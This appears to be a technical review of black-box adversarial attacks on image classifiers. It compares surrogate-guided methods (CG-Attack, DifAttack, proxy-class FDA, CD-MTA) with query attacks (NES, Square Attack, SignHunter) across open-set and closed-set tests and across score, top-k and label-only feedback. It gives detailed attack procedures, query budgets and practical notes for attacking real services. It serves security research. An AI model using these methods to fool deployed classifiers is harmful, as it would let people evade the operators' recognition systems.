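As Feng and colleagues conclude, CG-Attack still works against these targets and its successes remain quick. But the results do not support their claim that its surrogates help nearly as much as before. The split also halves the surrogates' training data, so even in the comparison with a control, some of the loss may come from weaker surrogates rather than unfamiliar data. The tables give one value per combination and no measure of spread, so the size of the effect of chance is unknown.

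Using a fixed target avoids most of these problems. The researcher divides the data into halves A and B and trains the target on A. The researcher then trains one group of surrogates on A and another on B, with the same number of models and the same architectures in each group. Running the attack once with each group gives a closed-set and an open-set result on the same target. Richards and colleagues similarly kept the number of classes and the amount of training data constant while varying the overlap between surrogate and target.

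### A generator that can be switched on and off

Yin and colleagues built a generator that supplies a starting perturbation to existing query attacks. Running the same query attack on the same target with and without this perturbation is another way to measure what surrogates contribute.

The generator is also a conditional flow model, but it learns by meta-learning. Yin and colleagues treat the attack on each picture as a separate task. They adjust a separate copy of the generator to each of several pictures for a few steps, then move the original weights towards the average of the copies' weights. After many rounds, the generator should need only a little adjustment for a new picture. During the attack, they also use the target's recorded outputs to retrain the surrogate's last layers, so that the surrogate behaves more like the target.

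A closed-set experiment on ImageNet suggests why this approach could transfer better than an ordinary white-box attack. When the surrogate and the target were the same ResNet-50, a 100-step gradient attack succeeded on every image and the generator on 74%. When the target was a ResNet-18, the gradient attack succeeded on 35.5% and the generator on 56.8%. The generator is less exact than the gradient attack, which fits one surrogate closely, but it depends less on that surrogate because it has learned what many successful perturbations have in common. Retraining the surrogate on the target's outputs raised first-query success by only about two percentage points on the ResNet-18 and one on another network.

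Besides their main open-set test, from CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-100, Yin and colleagues ran two tests with larger pictures. In one, they chose ten ImageNet classes and trained the surrogate on five and the targets on the other five. In the other, the generator learned from ImageNet, and the targets learned ten classes from Open Images, another public collection of photographs. These are the average queries for two query attacks with and without the generator, over the four targets of each test:

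| Test | Square Attack alone | With generator | Saving | SignHunter alone | With generator | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, closed set | 249 | 44 | 82% | 183 | 82 | 55% |
| CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-100 | 154 | 75 | 51% | 119 | 89 | 26% |
| ImageNet, closed set | 126 | 60 | 52% | 106 | 51 | 52% |
| ImageNet, other classes | 350 | 297 | 15% | 205 | 200 | 2% |
| ImageNet to Open Images | 219 | 157 | 28% | 244 | 194 | 20% |

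Each saving compares two runs on the same targets, so a harder or easier target affects both runs. The generator still helped in every row, but it saved less in each open-set test than in the corresponding closed-set test. When the ImageNet classes were split in two, the saving for SignHunter almost disappeared.

The generator helped SignHunter less in the open-set CIFAR test than in the closed-set one, although the query counts with the generator were similar, at 89 and 82. SignHunter alone took 119 queries in the open-set test and 183 in the closed-set test, so the CIFAR-100 targets were easier for it. The generator therefore saved 30 queries in the open-set test, compared with 101 in the closed-set test.

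The savings do not fully isolate the effect of the training data, because Yin and colleagues used different target architectures in the two CIFAR tests. Retraining the surrogate on the target's answers also involves comparing the two models' scores class by class, which can't be done directly when the surrogate has ten classes and the target has 100. Yin and colleagues do not explain what they did instead.

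Yin and colleagues also ran CG-Attack. In their closed-set CIFAR-10 test it averaged 233 queries, compared with 183 for SignHunter and the 53 that Feng and colleagues had measured for CG-Attack. Yin and colleagues used one surrogate where Feng and colleagues had used three, and some of the target networks differed. So the choice of surrogates can matter as much as the change from closed set to open set.

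CG-Attack's success rate also fell sharply in the test that split the ImageNet classes. These are the ranges over four targets:

| Attack | Surrogate | ImageNet, closed set | ImageNet, other classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| CG-Attack | yes | 90–97% | 36–64% |
| NES | no | 96–99% | 67–95% |
| SimBA | no | 82–100% | 21–53% |
| SignHunter | no | 99–100% | 98–100% |
| Square Attack | no | 99–100% | 100% |

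The unfamiliar surrogate may not be the cause of CG-Attack's failures, because SimBA's success rate fell even more and SimBA uses no surrogate. It only adds or subtracts one simple pattern at a time. The number of classes may explain much of the drop for both attacks. In the closed-set test, the targets were ordinary ImageNet networks with 1,000 classes, so an untargeted attack could succeed with any of 999 wrong answers. The open-set targets had only five classes, which left four wrong answers. Square Attack succeeded on every picture, so working perturbations existed within the bound, but some search methods had trouble finding them.

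A single query-only attack is therefore not a sufficient control. The targets would seem hardly changed if the control were SignHunter or Square Attack, but far more difficult if it were SimBA. The most suitable control uses the hybrid's search method without anything that came from the surrogates. For CG-Attack, this would be the same evolution strategy, the procedure that updates $\mu$ and $\sigma$, applied to a plain normal distribution of perturbations without the trained network.

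### DifAttack and the choice of search space

Liu and colleagues' open-set test comes closer to having such a control. Their attack, DifAttack, uses the same kind of search as NES but differs in what it searches. NES adds random changes directly to the pixel values, while DifAttack passes the changed picture through an autoencoder, a network that compresses a picture into features and reconstructs it from them.

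Liu and colleagues train the autoencoder on pairs of pictures, one clean and one altered to fool a surrogate. The network divides each picture's features into a visual part and an adversarial part, then swaps the parts between the two pictures. A picture rebuilt from the clean picture's visual part and the altered picture's adversarial part should look clean but still fool the surrogates. The opposite combination should look like the altered picture but fool none of them. When attacking a target, DifAttack keeps the original picture's visual part and uses the target's scores to search for an adversarial part that works. It does not use the surrogates during this search, so their classes don't have to match the target's.

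Liu and colleagues expect this to carry over to new datasets because the features must also be good enough to reconstruct ordinary images. They argue that the perturbations learned by CG-Attack depend more on the training set.

Their open-set test has surrogates trained on CIFAR-10, targets trained on CIFAR-100, a bound of 8/255 and a budget of 10,000 queries. The closed-set untargeted results in the paper are for ImageNet, so the two columns below differ in more than the shared training data:

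| Attack | Surrogates | Closed set, ImageNet | Open set, CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DifAttack | yes | 134 | 173 |
| CG-Attack | yes | 238 | 400 |
| SimBA | no | 610 | 420 |
| SignHunter | no | 875 | 433 |
| NES | no | 1,319 | 1,443 |

The values are averages over four targets. They cannot be compared directly with those of Feng and colleagues because they appear to include 10,000 queries for each failure. For example, Feng and colleagues reported 210 queries and 97.3% success for CG-Attack on an ImageNet ResNet. Liu and colleagues cite this result as 475 queries, which matches the average when failures are counted this way.

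In the open-set column, CG-Attack did about as well as SimBA and SignHunter, which agrees with the recalculated CIFAR-10 results, where its advantage over SignHunter also disappeared once failures were counted. DifAttack kept a clear lead, with 59% fewer queries than SimBA, the best query-only attack in the table. It succeeded on 100% of pictures for three of the targets and 98.5% for the fourth. DifAttack needed 88% fewer queries than NES in the open-set test and 90% fewer in the closed-set test, so by that comparison its trained features were almost as useful on a new dataset. Compared with SignHunter, however, its saving fell from 85% in the closed-set test to 60% in the open-set test.

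The large reduction in queries compared with NES is good evidence that the autoencoder helps on unfamiliar classes, since both attacks use the same type of search. It does not prove that separating the features into visual and adversarial parts is the reason. In a closed-set test on ImageNet, Liu and colleagues replaced the module that separates the features with a random division into two halves. On a ResNet, success fell from 100% to 84% and the average number of queries rose from 156 to 2,324. The simpler network also rebuilt pictures much less accurately, so poor reconstruction could explain part of the difference.

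*DifAttack++* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) extended the method with separate autoencoders for clean and perturbed pictures. In the March 2026 version, the closed-set variant starts its search from a perturbation computed on the surrogates. The open-set variant starts from the clean picture plus random noise, because surrogates with the wrong classes would give an unreliable start. Liu and colleagues ran both variants on the same eight ImageNet networks, so their results show the effect of the starting point when the target stays the same. Untargeted attacks on four older networks took an average of 19 queries with the surrogates' perturbation and 69 without it. On four more accurate networks, they took 113 and 267. Both variants used autoencoders trained on ImageNet, so the open-set variant still benefited from familiar data in this comparison.

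In the open-set test, the autoencoders were trained on ImageNet and the targets were two CLIP models. CLIP models learn from captioned pictures and classify a picture by comparing it with the text of each possible label. One target classified pictures from Food101, a collection of 101 types of dishes, and the other classified pictures from ObjectNet, a dataset of everyday objects photographed from unusual angles. Liu and colleagues compared their open-set variant only with attacks that do not use surrogates during the search, and found that it succeeded more often and with fewer queries.

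This test is closer to an attack on an unfamiliar service than a split of CIFAR-10 is, because the targets are much larger models that somebody else trained for general use. But the experimenters lose control over the overlap between datasets. They removed 131 ObjectNet classes that also occur in ImageNet, but they describe no such step for Food101, which shares classes such as pizza and guacamole with ImageNet. CLIP's and ImageNet's training pictures both came from the web, so the two training sets may also share pictures, and removing classes from the test doesn't remove those.

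## Aiming at a class that the surrogate does not have

An untargeted attack can work even when the surrogate and the model under attack have different classes, but a targeted attack normally works by raising the surrogate's score for the wanted class. If an attacker wants a picture of a monkey to be labelled "snake", and the surrogate has classes for lizards, fish and boats but not for snakes, the attacker has no snake score to raise.

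Inkawhich, Liang and colleagues proposed a way around this in *Can Targeted Adversarial Examples Transfer ...?*, their 2021 paper on disjoint label spaces. Their attack aims at a proxy class, which the surrogate has and which the target model tends to confuse with the class the attacker wants.

### The class correspondence matrix

To find a proxy, the attacker sends the target ordinary, unperturbed pictures from each of the surrogate's classes and tabulates the answers in a class correspondence matrix. Write $D_i$ for the pictures of surrogate class $i$ and $F(x)$ for the target's label. Each entry is the share of those pictures that the target puts in its own class $j$:

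$$M_{ij} = \frac{\text{number of pictures in } D_i \text{ with } F(x) = j}{\text{number of pictures in } D_i}$$

Here is a small matrix with invented numbers, in percent:

| Surrogate's class | "big cat" | "large vehicle" | "snake" | "beetle" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House cat | 81 | 2 | 9 | 8 |
| Small vehicle | 1 | 93 | 2 | 4 |
| Lizard | 12 | 3 | 71 | 14 |
| Boat | 3 | 78 | 8 | 11 |

An attacker who wants "snake" picks the row with the highest value in that column, which is "lizard" at 71%. For "large vehicle", the better of the two candidates is "small vehicle", ahead of "boat". No value in the "beetle" column exceeds 14%, so this surrogate has no good proxy for beetles.

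The target's predictions are informative because it must assign one of its labels to every picture, even one of something it wasn't trained on. Inkawhich and colleagues found many strong pairs, most of them intuitive. They suggest that paired classes share shapes, such as the thin jointed legs of beetles and spiders, or textures, such as the scales of lizards and snakes.

The attacker needs only labels for this step, not scores, and has to do it only once per target. The patterns looked much the same for three target architectures trained on the same data, so the matrix should stay useful if the owner changes the architecture but not the training data. Many pairs are obvious enough that an attacker could guess them without querying the target.

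### Output-layer and feature-space attacks

With a proxy in hand, the simplest attack is an ordinary targeted one with the proxy as its label. Inkawhich and colleagues used the Targeted Momentum Iterative Method (TMIM), which takes repeated gradient steps and carries part of each step's direction over into the next:

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \leq \epsilon} H\big(f(x+\delta),\, y_{\text{proxy}}\big)$$

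Here $f(x+\delta)$ is the surrogate's probabilities for all its classes, and $H$ is the cross-entropy, which for a single label equals minus the logarithm of that label's probability. $H$ is about 4.6 if the surrogate gives "lizard" a probability of 0.01, and about 0.1 if the probability is 0.9.

The alternative works on the surrogate's middle layers. A network processes a picture in stages, and each stage outputs a feature map, a grid of numbers that may record, for instance, where a scaly texture occurs. Only the last layer turns features into class scores. For the Feature Distribution Attack (FDA), the attacker picks a set of layers $\mathcal{L}$ and trains a small auxiliary classifier for each layer and proxy class. It takes the feature map $f_\ell(x)$ and estimates the probability that the picture belongs to that class. The attack then maximizes

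$$\frac{1}{|\mathcal{L}|} \sum_{\ell \in \mathcal{L}} \left[\, p\big(y_{\text{proxy}} \mid f_\ell(x+\delta)\big) + \eta\, \frac{\|f_\ell(x+\delta) - f_\ell(x)\|_2}{\|f_\ell(x)\|_2} \right]$$

The first term is high when the features look like those of the proxy class at every chosen layer. The second term increases as the features move away from those of the original picture. Its weight $\eta$ was at most 0.00001, so it has little effect unless the gradient of the first term almost vanishes.

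The argument for FDA is that its perturbation imitates scales, which the target may well have learned to recognize, so it has a better chance of transferring than TMIM's. TMIM pushes the image across the surrogate's boundary between lizards and its other classes, and the target has no such boundary.

### Disjoint ImageNet splits

To test the method, Inkawhich and colleagues built 30 broad classes out of five ImageNet classes each. "Big cat", for example, combines cougar, lynx, snow leopard, jaguar and tiger. They divided the 30 classes between the surrogates and the targets in two ways, with 15 for each. Test 1 has related concepts on both sides. The surrogates have house cats, the targets have big cats, and each side has two groups of dog breeds. In Test 2, the surrogates have all four groups of dogs, and the targets have all the cats and road vehicles.

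They attacked two surrogates together, a ResNet-50 and a DenseNet-121, and sent the results to targets with six other architectures. The bound was 16/255 and the attacks took ten steps. They chose FDA's layers by attacking one surrogate from the other, so the tuning cost no queries to the target. Each rate for one target rests on about 3,300 pictures that it had classified correctly before the attack. These are averages over the six targets for some of the pairs, in percent:

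| Test | Wanted class | Proxy | TMIM, any error | TMIM, wanted class | FDA, any error | FDA, wanted class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Dog (either group) | Spaniel | 27.6 | 13.8 | 75.4 | 69.2 |
| 1 | Large vehicle | Small vehicle | 26.3 | 6.2 | 75.8 | 65.3 |
| 1 | Snake | Lizard | 31.6 | 12.3 | 69.8 | 56.5 |
| 1 | Beetle | Insect | 29.6 | 8.1 | 68.0 | 32.0 |
| 1 | Beetle | Spider | 24.5 | 2.5 | 45.9 | 5.7 |
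| 1 | Large vehicle | Boat | 25.2 | 1.1 | 59.9 | 2.1 |
| 2 | Large vehicle | Train | 29.5 | 8.1 | 60.8 | 44.8 |
| 2 | Spider | Insect | 28.2 | 7.0 | 55.7 | 44.4 |
| 2 | House cat | Spaniel | 26.0 | 5.1 | 59.7 | 22.5 |
| 2 | Clothing | Instrument | 27.2 | 8.5 | 43.8 | 8.2 |
| 2 | Fungus | Fruit | 25.5 | 2.2 | 51.7 | 5.6 |

FDA did better than TMIM on every pair except clothing in Test 2. Its average targeted success was about 33% over the eleven pairs in Test 1 and 21% over the ten in Test 2, so success was lower with fewer related concepts.

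These attacks caused errors in the target model but did little to steer them toward the intended class. If an attack scattered pictures at random over the 14 wrong classes, each class would receive one fourteenth of the errors. For "large vehicle" with "boat" as the proxy, that would give a success rate of 4.3%, but the attack reached only 2.1%. For "beetle" with "spider" as the proxy, it would give 3.3%, not far below the 5.7% that FDA achieved.

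Yet "boat" and "small vehicle" were both among the strongest matches for "large vehicle" in the real matrix. A strong correspondence is therefore not enough for success, as Inkawhich and colleagues conclude. They also believe it is necessary, which seems likely, but they did not test this by attacking through weakly related classes.

Success also depends on the starting picture. With "lizard" as the proxy for "snake", 84% of monkey pictures were classified as snakes, but only 32% of clothing pictures were. With "insect" as the proxy for "beetle", success ranged from 51% for terriers to 16% for fungi, so no starting class was best for every target. An average success rate depends on the mix of starting pictures, which makes two tests with different mixes hard to compare.

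Two features of the design make the attack look stronger. The pairs were the most promising in the matrix, and they cover only nine of the 15 target classes in Test 1 and seven in Test 2. The rates therefore apply to an attacker who can choose a convenient class, which is a weaker threat than one who can produce a particular answer. Inkawhich and colleagues also compare their best rates with the roughly 50% that the best attacks of the time reached in ordinary ImageNet tests, where surrogate and target share all their classes. The targets in those tests had 1,000 narrow classes rather than 15 broad ones. A better comparison would be with attacks on the same targets that use surrogates trained on the targets' own 15 classes.

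### From objects to scenes

The third test is harder to dismiss on those grounds. The surrogates were three ImageNet networks, and the targets were three ready-made networks for Places365, a public collection of photographs of places in 365 classes. Inkawhich and colleagues chose 20 pairs from the matrix. Eight were classes that both datasets have, such as "barn", and twelve were related but different. Some of FDA's results, in percent:

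| Wanted class (Places365) | Proxy (ImageNet) | Any error | Wanted class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shoe shop | Shoe shop | 94.8 | 80.8 |
| Fountain | Fountain | 91.0 | 71.4 |
| Barn | Barn | 85.1 | 20.9 |
| Campsite | Mountain tent | 88.9 | 59.5 |
| Bedchamber | Four-poster bed | 92.0 | 55.3 |
| Church | Altar | 93.4 | 14.1 |
| Hot spring | Geyser | 83.7 | 6.6 |

Targeted success averaged about 44% for the shared classes and 26% for the related ones. Lacking the exact class therefore lowered the success rate, but the spread within each group was larger than the gap between the two averages. Even the 6.6% for "hot spring" is far above chance, because random errors would rarely hit one particular class out of 364.

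TMIM averaged about 3% on the shared classes and 2% on the others. It did poorly even when the surrogate had the target class, so the missing class can't be the main reason for its weakness. The main reason may be the number of steps, since TMIM took only ten here and longer runs by Suya and colleagues raised targeted success sharply. FDA is clearly better at ten steps, but the gap might narrow with more.

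### A few hundred queries on top

The perturbation from the surrogates can also serve as the start of a hybrid attack. Inkawhich and colleagues took ten steps with TMIM or FDA and then switched to the Random Gradient-Free method (RGF), a query attack that estimates the target's gradient from its answers to randomly changed copies of the picture. These are the average targeted success rates over eight pairs from Tests 1 and 2:

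| Attack | No queries | 500 queries | 1,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| RGF alone | 0% | 11% | 32% |
| TMIM, then RGF | 8% | 27% | 51% |
| FDA, then RGF | 43% | 68% | 82% |

TMIM's perturbation worked immediately on only 8% of pictures, but after 1,000 queries, RGF started from that perturbation was 19 percentage points ahead of RGF alone. The perturbation must therefore have helped with many pictures on which it had at first failed. So even a mediocre surrogate can help an attacker, provided that the target returns scores. RGF needs them to estimate a gradient, although the matrix does not.

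### What the proxy method assumes

The attacker needs pictures from the surrogate's training data, both for the matrix and for training FDA's auxiliary classifiers. These pictures are easy to get if the surrogate was trained on a public dataset.

Building the matrix also takes queries. Inkawhich and colleagues assume a small number, but for Places365 they used the whole ImageNet validation set of 50,000 images. Labelling these in one month would cost $73.50 at the Google Cloud prices given earlier. This is a modest sum for a matrix that serves every later attack on the same model, and a smaller sample might be enough. But a count of queries per image that leaves out those used to build the matrix understates how many the attack needs.

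The most doubtful assumption for a commercial service is that the target answers confidently on pictures outside its classes. A system with open-set recognition could reject the lizards, which would leave the "snake" column empty. In the laboratory, the target had no "lizard" label, so it classified many lizard pictures as "snake". A service with a very long label list that includes both animals would label them "lizard", and the matrix would no longer show that lizards are the best proxy for snakes, although scores for lower-ranked labels might still show it. This work did not test the matrix on a commercial service.

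### An example picture in place of a class

*Breaking Dataset Boundaries* (Gonçalves, Miyazaki and Omachi, 2025) describes a later method that needs no proxy classes, the Cross-Domain Multi-Targeted Attack (CD-MTA). The attacker specifies the target class with a picture of it. To make a model output "snake", the attacker supplies a photograph of a snake, and the surrogate needs neither a "snake" label nor a similar one. Some attacks on chat models also align one picture with another.

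The attack uses a generator, which needs training only once and can then perturb any picture without further gradient steps:

1. An encoder turns both the picture under attack, $x_s$, and the example picture, $x_t$, into feature maps.
2. A second module mixes the example's features into those of the attacked picture, position by position.
3. A decoder turns the mixture into a perturbation. The attack adds it to $x_s$, smooths the result and clips it to the bound of 16/255, which gives the finished picture $x'_s$.

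In training, the surrogate compares the finished picture with the example at one of its middle layers:

$$L_{\text{feat}} = 1 - \frac{f_\ell(x'_s) \cdot f_\ell(x_t)}{\|f_\ell(x'_s)\|\, \|f_\ell(x_t)\|}$$

This loss is 0 when the two feature maps point in the same direction and 1 when they are unrelated. It uses no class label. A second loss, $L_{\text{fr}}$, makes the same comparison with the generator's own encoder, and training minimizes $10 L_{\text{feat}} + L_{\text{fr}}$. Adding the second loss had little effect on success against most targets but raised it from 8% to 15% against one.

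A single example usually represents a class poorly because objects appear in different positions, such as a fox on the left of one picture and on the right of another. Earlier feature-based attacks averaged over positions or trained a separate detector for each class. CD-MTA keeps the positions and makes the perturbation imitate the particular fox in the example, at its position in that picture.

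In the first test, Gonçalves and colleagues trained the generator on pictures from 200 ImageNet classes and used it to target the other 800. With a ResNet-50 as the surrogate, CD-MTA made eight other ImageNet networks predict the intended class in 28% of cases on average, ranging from 7% on an Inception-v3 to 57% on a ResNet-152. GAKer, an earlier generator that also takes an example picture, averaged 14%, and CGNC, which takes a text description of the class, averaged 1%. Although the 800 classes were new to the generator, this is a closed-set test because the surrogate and the attacked networks had all learned those classes from the same photographs.

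The second test is open-set with other classes. The generator and the surrogate learned from ImageNet and the targets from seven other datasets. These are the results with the ResNet-50 surrogate, where the first three rows average three targets:

| Target's dataset | Classes | CGNC | GAKer | CD-MTA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB-200-2011 (bird species) | 200 | 0.5% | 1.0% | 9.4% |
| FGVC Aircraft | 100 | 1.8% | 0.9% | 15.0% |
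| Stanford Cars | 196 | 0.6% | 0.3% | 12.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 1.0% | 0.8% | 4.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 9.9% | 3.6% | 11.8% |
| STL-10 (everyday objects) | 10 | 10.2% | 3.9% | 6.7% |
| SVHN (house-number digits) | 10 | 9.9% | 2.0% | 19.3% |

If a test tries every class as the target on every picture, an attack that ignores the target class would score 1 divided by the number of classes. That is 10% for ten classes, almost exactly what CGNC scored. CD-MTA's 11.8% on CIFAR-10 is therefore only slightly better than chance, while its 9.4% on 200 bird species is nearly 20 times the chance rate. On STL-10, CD-MTA scored below both chance and CGNC with all three surrogates that Gonçalves and colleagues tried. This contradicts the abstract's general claim that CD-MTA outperforms earlier attacks across datasets. The researchers themselves call the cross-dataset results modest.

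These rates are much lower than FDA's best, but the tasks differ. CD-MTA aimed at every class of the target without queries, while FDA aimed at classes picked because they had good proxies. Nobody has run the two on the same targets.

They agree that the middle layers are the best place to attack. Gonçalves and colleagues trained versions of CD-MTA on different layers of the ResNet-50, and the layers with 14 × 14 feature maps worked best. Earlier layers did worse, probably because their features do not yet distinguish objects. The last layers and the class scores also did worse, and they seem too closely tied to the surrogate's own classes. The errors caused by the older generators support this explanation. When these generators aimed at unseen classes, about 30% of the errors they caused landed in the 200 classes used for training. The share for random noise was about 20%, as one would expect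 for 200 classes out of 1,000, and CD-MTA's share was similar to that of noise.

Gonçalves and colleagues also found a flaw in five earlier papers on targeted attacks across datasets. Those attacks trained their generators on pictures from one dataset but computed the loss with a classifier trained on the target's dataset. Through that classifier, the attacker had indirect access to data that was supposed to be unknown. Judging such a test therefore requires checking the surrogate's training data as well as the generator's.

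### How success changes as overlap falls

Test 1 and Test 2 compare only two levels of relatedness, so they show little about how attack success changes between them. The studies that varied overlap more systematically used untargeted attacks. In the study by Richards and colleagues, attacks sometimes succeeded more often when there was less overlap, and the pattern differed between datasets. Their perturbation bound was 0.3, which is about 76 steps out of 255 if pixel values run from 0 to 1. This is nearly five times the bound in the targeted tests above, so their results may not hold for smaller perturbations.

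Richards and colleagues also examined adversarial training, a defence that adds perturbed pictures to the training data. When both the surrogate and target used it on Mini-ImageNet, the target's accuracy under attack was up to 5.9 points lower than without it, and the gap grew as the models shared fewer classes. They suggest that the defence overfits to perturbations built from the defender's own classes. Adversarial training also usually lowers accuracy on clean pictures, which may explain part of the drop.

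Jalwana and colleagues measured how far the accuracy of ImageNet networks fell when the surrogates had learned from separately collected photographs, and when they had learned from ImageNet itself. The falls, in percentage points, were:

| Surrogates | Own photographs, 14 classes | Own photographs, about 25 classes | ImageNet, 1,000 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNet, DenseNet, one ResNet | 40 | 54 | 58 |
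| MobileNet, DenseNet, two VGGs | 55 | 57 | 68 |
| MobileNet, DenseNet, two ResNets | 61 | 58 | 72 |

With about 25 classes, the attacker lost between 4 and 14 points compared with full overlap. Some of that loss probably comes from having far fewer classes and training pictures, so the effect of unfamiliar data alone may be smaller. All the attacked pictures came from six classes that both sides had learned, such as "gorilla" and "tank". The experiment therefore shows that an untargeted attack still works with different photographs and a much shorter label list, but not what happens when the surrogate lacks the picture's class.

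In the reverse direction, with ImageNet surrogates, accuracy fell by an average of 31 points for target models with two classes, 38 for 14 classes and 50 for 25 classes. Jalwana and colleagues infer that models with fewer classes are more robust. Another possible explanation is that there are fewer possible wrong answers, as noted earlier for five-class targets. For targeted attacks, a short label list raises the measured success rate, because an attack that merely causes errors will hit the wanted class by chance more often.

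## Choosing a query attack by what the service returns

When adversarial examples made on surrogate models transfer poorly, an attacker has to query the target, and the choice of attack depends on what the target returns. An attack that measures small changes in a score cannot run on a service that returns only labels. In 2018, Ilyas and colleagues designed separate attacks for full-score, top-k and label-only feedback and tested all three on the same ImageNet network. Later attacks need far fewer queries, but these three show most clearly how the methods build on one another.

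### Full scores: a gradient from paired queries

With full scores, the attacker can express the goal as a number and check after every change whether it has improved. For a targeted attack, *BlackboxBench* (2023) uses the lead that the strongest rival has over the wanted class $t$. Here $s_j$ is the target's score for class $j$, and $x'$ is the picture as changed so far:

$$\Delta = \max_{j \neq t} s_j(x') - s_t(x')$$

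If a picture scores 0.70 for "monkey" and 0.05 for "snake", "monkey" leads by 0.65, and an attacker who wants "snake" succeeds once that lead drops below zero. Ilyas and colleagues use only the target class's probability $s_t$ and try to raise it.

To do this efficiently, the attacker needs a gradient. NES, short for Natural Evolution Strategies, estimates one from the scores of randomly changed pictures. Let $u$ be a list of random numbers from a standard normal distribution, one for each pixel value, and let $\sigma$ be a small step size. NES replaces the score at $x'$ with its average over the nearby pictures $x' + \sigma u$, because the gradient of this average can be written using scores alone:

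$$\nabla_{x'}\, \mathbb{E}\left[s_t(x'+\sigma u)\right] = \frac{1}{\sigma}\, \mathbb{E}\left[s_t(x'+\sigma u)\, u\right]$$

The formula follows from the shape of the normal distribution. As the centre $x'$ shifts, the logarithm of each nearby picture's probability density changes at the rate $u/\sigma$, so the gradient weights each random direction $u$ by the score found there.

In practice, the attacker draws $n$ directions and tries each one forwards and backwards:

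$$\hat{g} = \frac{1}{2n\sigma} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left[s_t(x'+\sigma u_i) - s_t(x'-\sigma u_i)\right] u_i$$

A picture with only two pixel values shows how this works. Suppose the score is linear with gradient (3, −1), so raising the first value by 1 adds 3 to the score and raising the second by 1 subtracts 1. The current score is 10 and $\sigma$ is 0.1:

| Direction | Score forwards | Score backwards | Difference divided by 2σ | Multiplied by the direction |
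|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 10.2 | 9.8 | 2 | (2, 2) |
| (1, −1) | 10.4 | 9.6 | 4 | (4, −4) |

The average of the last column is (3, −1), which is exactly the gradient, so four queries were enough to recover it. Taking the difference within each pair cancels the current score of 10. Without the pairs, that score would stay in every term and obscure the changes of a few tenths that the estimate depends on.

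The result is exact because the two directions are perpendicular and there are only two pixel values. The first pair alone would give (2, 2), which has the wrong sign for the second value. A 299 × 299 colour picture would need 268,203 perpendicular directions, so it would take the same 536,406 queries as nudging every pixel value separately.

Ilyas and colleagues used only 50 queries per gradient estimate, two for each of 25 random directions. The resulting estimate is almost perpendicular to the true gradient. For a linear score, the cosine between them is about $\sqrt{25/268{,}203}$, or 0.01, where 1 would be a perfect match. But the estimate still points toward higher scores, because each pair of queries contributes its direction with whichever sign raises the score. The attacker then moves every pixel value by 0.01 according to the sign of the estimate, clips the picture to the bound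 of 0.05 and estimates again. The median of 11,550 queries corresponds to 231 such steps.

These settings don't carry over directly to a real service. Ilyas and colleagues set $\sigma$ to 0.001, about a quarter of the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record. If the attacker starts from an ordinary picture and saves each changed copy as an 8-bit file, rounding undoes about 95% of the changes. A service that rounds its scores can also hide the small score differences that NES needs. A larger $\sigma$ helps with both problems but gives a coarser estimate of the gradient.

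Square Attack and SignHunter, which served as controls in the open-set tests, also use full scores. Suya and colleagues conclude that efficient random search, which Square Attack uses, works best when the test limits the change to each pixel value. In their 2023 survey, they put the success rate of targeted full-score attacks at nearly 100% within 10,000 queries, which is below the median query count for NES.

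### Top-k scores: starting from a picture of the wanted class

A service that returns only the highest scores usually won't include the label a targeted attacker wants. A picture of skiers might produce "snow", "winter" and "ski", with no score for "dog". Small random changes will not bring "dog" into the list, so every difference in the NES formula is zero and the attacker learns nothing.

Untargeted attacks hardly have this problem. Suya and colleagues point out that when the goal is any wrong answer, most full-score attacks need only the score of the correct class. That class stays at the top of the list until the attack succeeds. An attack that also tracks the highest-scoring wrong class needs at least two scores.

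For targeted attacks, Ilyas and colleagues reverse the search. They begin with a photograph that the target already gives the wanted label, then gradually make it look like the original picture:

1. Take a photograph of the wanted class and bring each of its pixel values to within 0.5 of the original picture's.
2. Use NES to estimate the gradient of the wanted label's score, and take a step that raises this score.
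3. Tighten the limit by 0.001 and clip the picture to it. If the wanted label drops out of the list, try a smaller step. If even the smallest step fails, loosen the limit again and tighten it by half as much next time.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the limit is 0.05 and the wanted label is at the top.

Suppose one pixel value is 0.2 in the original and 0.9 in the photograph of a dog. Clipping first lowers the 0.9 to 0.7, and by the end it limits the value to at most 0.25. The finished picture looks like the skiers, but the attacker started from the dog photograph and had a score to follow throughout.

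If the service returns only the top label and its score, the attacker must keep the target label in first place throughout the attack, because the service gives no feedback on any other class. Juuti, Atli and Asokan (2019) include this condition in their definition of the attack in *Making targeted black-box evasion attacks effective and efficient*.

The gradual approach takes many queries. Going from 0.5 to 0.05 in steps of 0.001 takes at least 450 rounds, or at least 22,500 queries at 50 queries per gradient. Surrogates can shorten the search. Juuti and colleagues reached 94% success with an average of 13,219 queries by switching between surrogate-guided and query-only methods.

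### Labels without scores

A label-only service removes the number that NES differentiates, so Ilyas and colleagues construct a substitute. They add small random noise to the current picture many times and count how often the target still returns the wanted label. If the service returns one label, the substitute score is in effect the share of noisy copies that keep it:

$$\hat{S}(x') = \frac{\text{noisy copies of } x' \text{ that still get label } t}{\text{noisy copies sent}}$$

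A picture well inside the region of "dog" keeps its label under noise, while one near the edge often loses it. The attack therefore scores a picture by the share of its noisy copies that are still labelled "dog". If 40 of 50 copies are, the score is 0.8, and a change that raises the count to 45 has moved the picture in a useful direction. If the service returns an ordered list of labels, the attack also uses the wanted label's position, and a higher position adds more to the score.

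The substitute score then replaces the real score in the top-k attack, which again starts from a photograph of the wanted class. The substitute is informative only near the edge of the region, because deep inside the region all 50 copies keep the label and the score stays at 1. Shrinking the limit keeps the picture close to the edge.

The published experiment added noise of at most 0.001 to each pixel value. If the original picture has whole-number pixel values, saving the noisy copies as 8-bit files would round the noise away and produce 50 identical images, so an attack on a real service needs stronger noise.

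### What each loss of information cost in 2018

All three attacks in the main test were targeted, with a random target class for each image and a bound of 0.05:

| What the attacker sees | Images | Success rate | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores | 1,000 | 99.2% | 11,550 |
| Top label and its score | 1,000 | 93.6% | 49,624 |
| Top label only | 100 | 90% | 2.7 million |

When the service hid all but the top score, the attack needed about four times as many queries, and hiding that score as well multiplied that number by another 54. The success rates differ much less. With only 100 images, a measured rate of 90% is compatible with a true rate of about 83% to 94%, so the label-only attack may have been as reliable as the top-score attack.

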